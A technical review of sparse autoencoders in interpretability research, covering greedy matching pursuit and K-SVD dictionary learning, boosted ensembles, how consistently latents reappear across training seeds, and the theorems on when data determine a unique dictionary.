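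Greedy selection can do much better in typical cases. *Sparse Approximation and Recovery by Greedy Algorithms* proves that orthogonal matching pursuit recovers random sparse signals exactly with high probability. How far this result applies to neural networks depends on how random their features are. Greedy selection fails when features often occur together and the dictionary contains an atom that resembles their mixture.

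### Learning the dictionary atom by atom

So far the dictionary has been fixed, but interpretability researchers have to learn it, and order can matter there too. K-SVD, a classic algorithm for this (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006), alternates between two stages. It first computes a sparse code for every activation, usually with orthogonal matching pursuit. It then updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes the activations that use it, subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms, and uses a singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the single direction that best fits what remains. It replaces the atom with that direction and updates the atom's coefficients at the same time.

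K-SVD updates each atom using the latest version of the others, so the order of updates can change the dictionary. Suppose the data contain only multiples of (1, 1, 1), the starting atoms are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and each code may use both. Neither atom can represent the third coordinate. If K-SVD starts with the first atom, it subtracts the second atom's contribution from (1, 1, 1), which leaves (1, 0, 1). The first atom becomes (0.707, 0, 0.707), which reduces the error to zero, so the second atom doesn't change. In the opposite order, the second atom becomes (0, 0.707, 0.707) and the first doesn't change.

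Whichever atom is updated first absorbs everything that the starting dictionary could not represent. Both final dictionaries have zero error, so further rounds would change neither. A different random start could lead to other dictionaries. More varied data would rule out many of them, but more than one might remain.

Most theoretical guarantees for this family of methods are local. Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues proved one in 2016 for a method that alternates between sparse coding and updating the dictionary. The method converges to the true dictionary if the atoms overlap little enough, the codes are random and sparse, and the starting dictionary is close to the true one. The permitted starting error shrinks in proportion to 1/s², where s is the number of atoms in each code, so doubling s requires a start four times as close. Their method refits all the atoms at once by least squares,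 so the theorem does not cover the atom-by-atom updates of K-SVD. It also does not cover random starts far from the true dictionary, which researchers usually use.

A method can learn the right atoms even when its codes contain mistakes. *From Flat to Hierarchical (2025)* cites proofs that a rough coding step, such as a single layer that sets negative values to zero, can be enough. This paper is a companion to the one by Costa and colleagues and the main source on matching pursuit in SAEs.

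### Matching pursuit inside a sparse autoencoder

The matching pursuit SAE replaces the usual encoder with a greedy loop that uses the atoms themselves to select latents, so it has no separate encoder weights. Training adjusts all the atoms together, so only the selection for each input is sequential, whereas K-SVD also updates the dictionary one atom at a time.

The argument for this design is that it suits hierarchical features. Suppose "animal" has one direction and "dog" adds a perpendicular one. An ordinary SAE is trained to use few latents, so its "dog" latent tends to absorb the "animal" direction, and the "animal" latent then activates too little on inputs about dogs. Greedy selection can take "animal" first and then look for "dog" in what remains. *From Flat to Hierarchical* calls the structure of such a hierarchy conditional orthogonality, meaning that directions on different levels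 are perpendicular, while those on the same level may overlap.

The clearest test used an artificial tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions. Three of the 11 top-level features had three children each, and a child could be active only when its parent was. When features on the same level did not overlap, or had a correlation of 0.3, the matching pursuit SAE recovered the true directions and coefficients. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs (two common designs) showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which train each nested group of latents to reconstruct the input on its own, sometimes avoided absorption but introduced spurious negative correlations between siblings. At a correlation of 0.6, the matching pursuit SAE only partly recovered the structure, and at 0.9 every design did worse.

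The published errors are medians over 10 runs. Some Matryoshka runs failed outright while others succeeded, which suggests sensitivity to the seed. At low correlation, every matching pursuit run found the true dictionary, so those runs must agree with one another. But the test has as many dimensions as features, so it lacks the superposition that makes atoms resemble mixtures of other atoms.

On four image models, the matching pursuit SAE reconstructed activations better than the other designs at the same sparsity. The atoms in its dictionary overlapped more, but those it selected for any one input overlapped less. Costa and colleagues saw a coarse-to-fine order on images of handwritten digits, where early steps tended to select atoms that looked like whole digits and later steps added pen strokes. With CLIP, which represents images and captions in a common space, ordinary SAEs learned mostly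 latents that responded only to images or only to text, while many matching pursuit latents responded to both.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* suggests that the early steps capture what is specific to images or text and leave the shared content for later steps. Late latents could also respond to both images and text because they correct errors from earlier steps, as in the three-atom example. The comparison of reconstruction on image models used one trained SAE per setting, so it can't show how much results vary between seeds. The experiments also didn't measure order dependence, which could be done by forcing the second-best atom into the first step and checking how much of the code changes.

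The published algorithm also differs from the original by picking the atom with the largest dot product instead of the largest absolute dot product, so it cannot subtract an atom. In the three-atom example, it would pick the third, first and second atoms and then stall at a squared error of 0.403, because fixing the overshoot requires a negative step. The guarantee that the error approaches the lowest possible value comes from the original algorithm, which allows negative steps.

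### Better reconstruction, worse features

A harder test gave a very different result. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained several kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents on artificial activations, using five seeds for each sparsity level. The activations had 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. Some features formed hierarchies, and some tended to occur together.

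The matching pursuit SAE explained the most variance but was poor at recovering the true directions and detecting when a feature was active. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both, despite reconstructing poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite the same pattern in language models, where matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score badly on a standard benchmark of feature quality.

They then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 to change how tightly the features were packed. As packing increased, the matching pursuit SAE explained more variance but matched the true features less well, while the other SAEs explained less variance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the matching pursuit SAE exploits accidental overlaps between features to reduce its error. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks (2026)* repeats this explanation.

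The three-atom example shows why this is possible. In one step, the blend reduces the squared error from 2 to 0.56, while either correct atom would reduce it only to 1. Training that rewards low error with few latents can therefore favor keeping blends in the dictionary. Greedy selection adds flexibility because later steps can correct the errors that blends leave.

The cosine between a true direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, so μ is at least 0.15 and Tropp's bound guarantees recovery of at most three active features. The bound is pessimistic, but three is far below the benchmark's 34, and the same limit would apply even to a matching pursuit given the true dictionary.

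The benchmark is also demanding because it has four times as many features as latents, so no SAE could give every feature its own latent, and some mixing was unavoidable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they expect language models to contain more features than any SAE has latents. The benchmark also assumes that every feature is a single direction, as did the tree experiment. The two results are compatible if greedy selection helps with clean hierarchies and hurts when thousands of directions overlap. The second situation is closer to what the superposition hypothesis predicts for real networks.

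For most designs, the scores varied so little across the five seeds that the spread is invisible in the published graphs. Average quality is therefore reproducible, but the latents may not be, because two SAEs can recover different features equally well.

### Training each autoencoder on the leftovers

Boosted SAEs use a sequential procedure to learn dictionaries rather than to select atoms. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) train one SAE on the activations, then train each later SAE on what the earlier ones together failed to reconstruct. Each SAE has its own dictionary, and the final reconstruction is the sum of their outputs. Earlier SAEs stay fixed, so the procedure is greedy over whole dictionaries.

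Ensembles of eight boosted SAEs explained between 96.1 and 99.8 percent of the variance on three language models. On each model, this was more than either a single large SAE or naive bagging explained with the same total number of latents. Naive bagging trains eight SAEs separately from different random starts and averages their outputs.

This study did measure seed dependence. For each latent in one run, Gadgil and colleagues found the most similar latent in any of four other runs, then averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs. The table gives the results.

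| Language model | One large SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |

These stability scores can't isolate the effect of learning features in sequence. Boosting scores much higher than one large SAE, but bagging, which has no sequence, scores higher still. Part of bagging's score comes from how the measure works. A bagged ensemble is eight ordinary SAEs, so each latent can be matched against latents from 32 independently trained SAEs, while a latent in the large SAE can be matched against those from only four. The measure also lets many latents share the same match, unlike the one-to-one pairing that Wang and colleagues used.

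Gadgil and colleagues say boosting is less stable than bagging because its later SAEs learn more specific features. In Pythia-160M, for example, a latent from the first SAE responded to programming concepts in general, and one from the last to particular terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". Boosting may also be less stable because differences between runs accumulate. If two runs begin with different first SAEs, they leave different remainders, so every later SAE trains on different data. Comparing complete ensembles doesn't separate the two explanations, but one could do so by keeping the first SAE fixed and changing only the later seeds, then doing the reverse.

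Bagged and boosted ensembles also distribute a concept differently. When a classifier could use only the latent most associated with a concept, bagging was more accurate on three of four tasks. With two latents, boosting was more accurate on all four, and its accuracy at identifying a document's language rose from 92.0 to 96.3 percent. The differences on some tasks were well within the margin of error.

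Boosting did better than bagging at removing a concept. Gadgil and colleagues deleted the 20 latents most associated with gender and measured how much this helped a biased classifier tell professors from nurses, on a scale where 1 means matching a classifier trained on balanced data. Boosting scored 0.066 and bagging 0.021, so even boosting closed less than 7 percent of the gap between the two classifiers. They suspect that bagging learned more than 20 similar gender latents, so some remained after the deletion.

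## Do sparse autoencoders with different seeds find the same features?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data with different seeds find only some of the same features. In the main studies, between 30 and 75 percent of the latents in one SAE had a close match in another. The range is wide partly because researchers define a match differently and because agreement depends on the SAE's design, its size and how long it trains. Some latents reappear in nearly every run, but others, mostly ones that rarely activate, reappear in almost none.

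### Comparing two dictionaries

Researchers usually pair the latents of two SAEs by the cosine similarity of their atoms. Gadgil and colleagues matched each latent to its nearest counterpart in the other SAE, which lets several latents share a partner. Wang and colleagues used one-to-one matching. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

The two methods can give different answers. Suppose one SAE has latents A1 and A2, the other has B1 and B2, and the cosines between their atoms are as follows.

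| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Nearest matching assigns both A1 and A2 to B1, for an average similarity of 0.875. One-to-one matching assigns A1 to B1 and A2 to B2, because their total similarity (0.95 + 0.3) is higher than that of the opposite assignment (0.2 + 0.8), and the average falls to 0.625. The choice of matching method has made little difference in real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of matched latents with both methods, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods produced nearly identical sets.

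Many studies count two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Random atoms would almost never be this similar. Among 16,384 random atoms in a 768-dimensional space, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.14 with it. But 0.7 is still a loose standard, since two atoms can be 46 degrees apart and still match, with about half of each atom's squared length perpendicular to the other.

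Researchers also have to choose between counting matches and averaging the similarities. If half of the pairs have a cosine of 1 and half have 0.6, the average is 0.8, but only half of the pairs pass the threshold. If every pair has a cosine of 0.8, the average is the same and all of them pass.

### Why similar reconstruction is not enough

Two SAEs can reconstruct the activations equally well with different latents, so comparing their reconstructions, though much easier than comparing their latents, doesn't show whether they found the same features. Suppose the activations lie in a plane and an SAE has three atoms, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring atoms, so positive multiples of those two reproduce it exactly. A second SAE with atoms at 60, 180 and 300 degrees also has zero error. But the nearest atoms in the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart,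 with a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match.

The training objective can sometimes break this tie. The activation (1, 0) needs one latent with coefficient 1 in the first SAE, but two latents with coefficient 1 each in the second. The basic SAE from the first section penalises the total size of the coefficients (an L1 penalty), so its loss would be lower with the first dictionary if most activations looked like this one. A TopK SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, so with k = 2 its loss is the same for both dictionaries.

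SAEs can also reconstruct well without finding the right features, as the matching pursuit results showed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported a test on synthetic data in which SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 9 percent of the true features.

### Thirty percent or 0.80?

The figure of 30 percent comes from Paulo and Belrose, who trained TopK SAEs on several language models. The SAEs in each comparison were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. To match latents, they ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the atoms. They used a strict criterion, counting a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

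By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42 percent of them on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. The similarities formed two groups, one of close matches and one of largely unrelated pairs, which the algorithm matched only because it had to pair every latent.

Even with nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 percent chance of having a match in each new run, only about 1 percent would be unmatched after eight comparisons (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). So latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear.

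Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report a much more optimistic figure in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They match atoms one to one and average the absolute values of the cosines, which gives about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. They argue that researchers should publish this score alongside reconstruction and sparsity, and they cite a uniqueness theorem to explain why TopK SAEs could agree under ideal conditions.

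The average of 0.80 measures how similar the paired latents were, not what share of their latents the SAEs had in common. In one comparison on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found that 83 percent of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Together with the average, this implies that between about half and 83 percent of the latents would pass a threshold of 0.7. Their measure is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder. It also uses absolute values, so it treats two atoms that point in opposite directions as a perfect match, although they would be separate latents in most SAEs.

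The measure probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison on Pythia-160M, the average similarity was 0.72 for latents whose two matchings agreed and 0.33 for the others, so the overall average is at most 0.72, still below 0.80.

The SAEs also differed. Song and colleagues used half as many latents on Pythia-160M, and trained on the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) instead of the output of a feedforward layer. They also tried several sparsity settings for each design and reported the one with the highest agreement. Their figure is therefore a better guide to the agreement a well-chosen SAE can achieve than to what to expect from an arbitrary one.

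The table compares these results with those of Gerasimov and colleagues, who used a third definition. All of them are for TopK SAEs.

| Study | Language model | Latents | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | Latents matched by both encoder and atom | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Latents matched by both encoder and atom | 42% |
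| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Latents with a similar atom in another run | About 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average similarity of paired atoms | 0.82 |

### How often each latent reappears

Most studies compare a few runs, which gives an overall score but little information about any one latent. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 64 active latents per input. Each SAE trained on the same billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

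The average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, so we should expect about 75 percent of latents to match between two of the SAEs. This figure can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42 and 30 percent, though the definition of a match is looser here.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other runs (at least 91 of 95) and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent (at most 4 of 95). By this standard, 52 percent of the latents were stable, 10 percent were unstable, and 38 percent were in between. These shares are a little uncertain because they also report 45 percent stable and 8 percent unstable for what appears to be the same setting.

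Stable and unstable latents tend to respond to different things. A language model wrote a short explanation of each latent based on the texts that activated it. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the explanations for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of the explanations for unstable latents and 32 percent of those for stable ones. For example, one unstable latent responded to words beginning with "Tor", and one stable latent responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. In a test with 100 latents, GPT-5 classified them as stable or unstable from the explanations alone with 88 percent accuracy.

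Unstable latents were also active less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern on Pythia-160M, where the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 across runs and the most common had 0.96. Their simulations suggest this happens because SAEs devote a disproportionate share of their latents to common features. When one group of features was twice as common as another, it received about 2.5 times as many latents, which left too few for the rare groups.

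How often an individual latent activates does not reliably predict whether it has a match in other runs, though. Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents that activated more often than latents with a match in every run.

### What happens without the unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable latents matter by masking them, which means setting their coefficients to zero. They measured how much worse the SAE then reconstructed the activations. They also put the masked reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. To make up for the lower activity of unstable latents, they masked four of them for every stable one.

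Masking unstable latents changed the reconstruction only slightly and had a modest effect on GPT-2's predictions. Masking a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage, even though the masked unstable latents were together active about 1.6 times as often.

Most of what an SAE contributes to reconstruction therefore comes from latents that other runs would also find. But the test averages over ordinary text, so it doesn't show that every unstable latent is unimportant. A latent active on one token in a hundred thousand could matter a great deal on that token while barely affecting the average.

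Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from latents that recurred across runs. After further training, some of those latents became less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions can help with reconstruction and aren't just noise.

### The design of the SAE

Agreement between seeds depends heavily on how the SAE enforces sparsity. The table shows results from Gerasimov and colleagues for SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2.

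| SAE design | Active latents per input | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |

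ReLU SAEs set negative entries of the code to zero and rely on the L1 penalty for sparsity. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several limits.

ReLU SAEs agreed most across seeds but reconstructed the activations worst at a similar number of active latents. Worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain their stability, because the ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32 explained almost the same variance, yet 76 percent of the ReLU latents were stable, compared with 62 percent of the TopK latents. One reason may be that an L1 penalty can distinguish between dictionaries that are equally good under TopK, as in the example of two dictionaries in a plane. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK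 SAEs, and suggested that the abrupt cutoff in TopK creates more local optima in which training can get stuck.

Song and colleagues found the opposite in a 2025 preprint. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs scored 0.82, JumpReLU SAEs 0.49, and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty 0.47. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU rose to 0.74, while TopK scored 0.79 and ReLU 0.57.

Dead latents, which almost never activate, may explain much of this disagreement. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia-160M had many of them. Training does little to move a dead latent towards any particular direction, so it is unlikely to resemble its partner in another run, but it still counts in the average. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra training loss that brings dead latents back into use. The sparsity settings may also matter, since the best ReLU SAE on Pythia-160M had the strongest L1 penalty that Song and colleagues tried,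 and an even stronger one might have scored higher. Nobody has yet compared the designs on the same activations with both measures, so it is too early to call either design more stable in general.

### The number of latents

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with more latents shared a smaller fraction of them across seeds. Agreement also fell when more latents could be active at once, as in the TopK rows of the table. They concluded that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". The low figure for Llama fits this trend, but Llama is also a much larger model than Pythia-160M, so comparing them can't separate the effect of SAE size from that of model size.

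Song and colleagues generated activations from a known dictionary and compared SAEs with one another and with that dictionary. Agreement was lower when the SAEs had too many or too few latents.

| True features | Latents | Similarity to true features | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 160 latents for 80 features, each SAE found nearly all the true directions, but the runs filled the spare latents differently. Two SAEs can therefore disagree even when each has found almost every true feature. When there were only 80 latents for 800 features, no run could represent everything, and different runs represented different parts.

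In real networks, the effect of adding latents depends on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536 reduced the unstable share from 8.0 to 5.1 percent on layer 7 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6 to 47 percent on layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The unstable share also varies by layer. With 16,384 latents, it was 22 percent at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3 percent at layer 10.

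### Agreement takes longer than reconstruction

Some of the disagreement comes from stopping training too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small network that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss stopped improving within 20 epochs (passes through the training data), but the average similarity between each atom and its nearest match in another run kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs before levelling off at 0.73.

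Random dictionaries would score about 0.30 in this setting. This is high because the space has only 128 dimensions and each feature is matched to the most similar of many candidates. A raw similarity score can therefore be misleading, and Liu derives the chance level mathematically so that researchers can report agreement relative to it.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports an even larger gap. When training was short, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between atoms was within 1.5 percent of the chance level, so an SAE stopped at that point would reconstruct well but have atoms about as reproducible as random ones.

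Training time may also account for part of the effect of size. Liu compared dictionaries of very different sizes on Pythia-410M, and with enough training all of them reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs of different sizes on the same 8 billion tokens, so their larger SAEs may have been less fully trained.

More training reduces the disagreement but does not remove all of it. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the length of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 percent. The stable share was still growing at 10 billion tokens, but at a slowing rate. So at least in this setting, a small part of the dictionary seems to depend on the starting weights no matter how long training lasts.

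High agreement early in training can also be misleading. Resampling, a common technique, gives dead latents new weights during training. In Liu's experiment, it raised the similarity between runs to 0.888 by epoch 10, well above the final value without resampling, but the similarity then fell below that value. Liu attributes the spike to the training procedure rather than to shared structure in the data.

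Two latents with similar atoms can still behave differently, because their encoder weights may differ. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that longer training made the atoms more similar, but agreement on when latents activate and what they do took longer to improve. Anyone using a latent as a detector should therefore compare its activations on new text as well as its atom.

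### Different latents in the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that the latents that never stabilize are different descriptions of the same part of activation space rather than random leftovers.

Effective rank is roughly the number of dimensions that a set of atoms fills. In GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the unstable atoms had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, depending on the cutoff, compared with about 620 for an equally large set of stable atoms. The main directions of the unstable atoms in one run accounted for the unstable atoms in a second run nearly as well as the second run's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms in one SAE worked about equally well on others.

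A 450-dimensional subspace still covers more than half of the space's dimensions. A random subspace that large would capture 59 percent of an atom's squared length on average, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. The evidence shows that unstable atoms concentrate in similar regions, but these regions are much broader than a plane or a handful of directions.

The synthetic experiment from the first section shows how the effect can arise. Gerasimov and colleagues generated 32-dimensional activations, each the sum of eight features from a set of 100. Eighty of the features had directions spread throughout the space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 features almost perfectly every time. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs and matched the true directions poorly, though the runs agreed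 on the subspace better than chance.

This resembles the example of three atoms in a plane. When many features share a few dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct their combinations with any of several sets of atoms, and the starting weights determine which set it learns. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way, and the experiment can't show how many do.

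### Latents from an untrained network

Stable latents get better explanations on average, so a researcher who cannot train dozens of SAEs might hope to recognise real features by whether they make sense. In the usual test of an explanation, a language model uses it to predict which texts activate the latent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones.

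But a latent with a good explanation won't necessarily reappear under a different seed. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865, where 0.5 is chance. Yet the latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE might never have learned that an SAE could find the first latent.

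Explanations of SAE latents can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models of many sizes, with weights randomised in several ways. In many settings, the explanations and reconstructions scored about as well as those for trained models. One plausible reason is that a random network still passes on information about which word it received, so an SAE can find latents for particular words. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract the latents are.

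Random parts inside the SAE can also be hard to detect. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose atoms or activation patterns were restricted to random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. For causal editing (changing the model's output by changing latents), the restricted versions scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

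Agreement between seeds distinguished a trained network from a random one, which explanation scores failed to do. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a trained GPT-2 and on one with random weights, keeping everything else the same. Across a wide range of cosine thresholds, the SAEs on the trained network had many stable latents, while those on the random network had few, and most of their latents were unstable. The latents from the random network could still get high explanation scores.

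## When do the data determine a unique dictionary?

Data determine a unique dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its atoms, if the codes are sparse and the atoms are distinct enough and occur in enough different combinations. In language models, common features that vary independently may meet these conditions. Features that depend on one another often don't, for example a category and its members, or the coordinates of a curved concept such as the days of the week.

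Whether an activation has only one sparse code in a known dictionary is a separate question from whether only one dictionary provides sparse codes for all the activations. Even when both the code and the dictionary are unique, training may not find them.

### One code for a known dictionary

The spark of a dictionary D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. Suppose an activation has two exact codes, z and z′, that each use at most k atoms. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ uses at most 2k atoms. If the spark is greater than 2k, those atoms are linearly independent, so z = z′ and the code is unique.

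Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) note in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* that almost every dictionary meets the spark condition if d is at least 2k. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, this allows up to 384 active latents, far more than SAEs normally use. However, checking whether a particular dictionary meets the condition is NP-hard.

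The spark condition is less useful when reconstruction is imperfect. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.99 are linearly independent, but an activation halfway between them is only about 0.07 from each. An SAE that may use one latent could pick either with the same small error. The restricted isometry property (RIP) rules this out by requiring that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with a given number of nonzero entries. Suppose it holds for 2k entries, and two codes with k atoms each reconstruct an activation to within ε. Then ‖D(z − z′)‖ is at most 2ε, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). With δ = 0.1, this is 2.1ε. For the two atoms with a cosine of 0.99, δ is 0.99 and the limit is 20ε, which the halfway activation reaches.

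Both conditions allow negative coefficients, so they can be stricter than necessary for an ordinary SAE. The three atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees have a spark of 3, which is too low to guarantee unique codes that use at most two atoms. The activation at 60 degrees is the sum of the first two atoms, but also −1 times the third. An SAE with only positive coefficients can't use the second code, so its codes in this example are unique.

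A unique code can still be hard to find. In the earlier example, where a blend matches the input better than its parts do, the three atoms are linearly independent, so (1, 1, 0) has exactly one code. Matching pursuit still picks the wrong atom first.

### One dictionary for the data

Codes can be unique even when the dictionary is not. For example, atoms at 60, 180 and 300 degrees reconstruct the plane as well as atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees do. For the dictionary to be unique, the data must also contain enough different combinations of atoms.

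Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that a dictionary is unique if it meets the spark condition and the data contain k + 1 random samples from every combination of k atoms. Any other dictionary of the same size that gives every sample an exact code with k atoms must then have the same atoms, up to order and scale.

The case k = 2 shows the main idea. Activations made from atoms 1 and 2 fill a plane. With enough samples from that plane, any rival dictionary must use the same pair of its own atoms for at least two samples that point in different directions, so that pair spans the same plane. Atoms 1 and 3 fill another plane, and the two planes meet in a line along atom 1. Because the rival dictionary has no more atoms than the original, a combinatorial argument shows that one of its atoms must lie along that line.

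If atom 1 occurred only with atom 2, the data would determine the plane they span but not the individual atoms. The K-SVD example in which every activation was a multiple of (1, 1, 1) failed for a similar reason.

Garfinkle and Hillar extend the theorem to noisy data and show that fewer combinations can be enough. For instance, it can be enough for runs of k neighbours to occur together when the atoms are arranged in a circle. One example has five perpendicular atoms, e₁ to e₅, and a sixth equal to e₁ + e₃ + e₅. If each activation combines two neighbours in the circle, the data determine all six atoms. But a unique dictionary doesn't guarantee unique codes. The activation e₃ + e₅ can be written as the third atom plus the fifth or as the sixth minus the first.

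The theorem also covers dictionaries with too many atoms, but the guarantee weakens quickly. If each true atom occurs in r combinations, every spare atom can remove the guarantee for r − 1 true ones. Suppose 4,096 true atoms are arranged in a circle and 40 neighbours are active at a time, so r is 40. With 100 spare atoms, Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem guarantees recovery of only 196 true atoms. SAEs can do much better, as they did in the simulations by Song and colleagues with twice as many latents as features.

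These theorems also require far more data than anyone has. There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 latents out of 4,096, and Hillar and Sommer require 41 samples from each combination. The circular arrangement reduces the number of combinations to 4,096, but the proof then requires more than 10⁹⁸ samples from each. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so smaller datasets may still determine the dictionary. However, we can't use these theorems to prove that for a real SAE.

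### The same dictionary with different codes

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello adapt these ideas to SAEs in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They first prove that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and still produce different codes. A two-dimensional version of their construction has the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). The first two reconstruct (1, 1) with coefficients of 1 each, and the last two with coefficients of about 0.745. A TopK SAE with two active latents can use either pair with zero error, so its loss does not favor one over the other.

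The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. All the atoms in the construction lie in a k-dimensional subspace. The alternative encoder can be any continuous function, whereas an ordinary SAE encoder is nearly linear. The abstract's claim that theory shows SAEs to be "highly unstable" therefore goes further than the proof.

Nelson and colleagues relax the RIP to get a positive result. Their approximate version requires the property only for the set of latents active on either of two random inputs. This avoids checking combinations that never occur in the data.

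They estimate how well an SAE meets the condition by summing each atom's squared cosines with the other atoms in a pooled set, then averaging these sums. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. A TopK SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.183, and one trained with a penalty on overlap scored 0.114. However, a low average can hide two nearly parallel atoms. If 80 atoms were perpendicular except for one pair with a cosine of 0.99, the score would be only about 0.025, but the SAE could easily confuse that pair.

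Their second theorem concerns two SAEs that both satisfy the approximate condition and reconstruct every activation to within ε. As ε shrinks to zero, their dictionaries and codes become identical, apart from order and sign. The theorem also makes two assumptions about the codes:

- Active latents must mix enough that each latent is sometimes the only one that two inputs share, and any two latents sometimes occur on inputs that share none.
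- Within each combination of k active latents, the coefficients must vary enough to fill a k-dimensional region.

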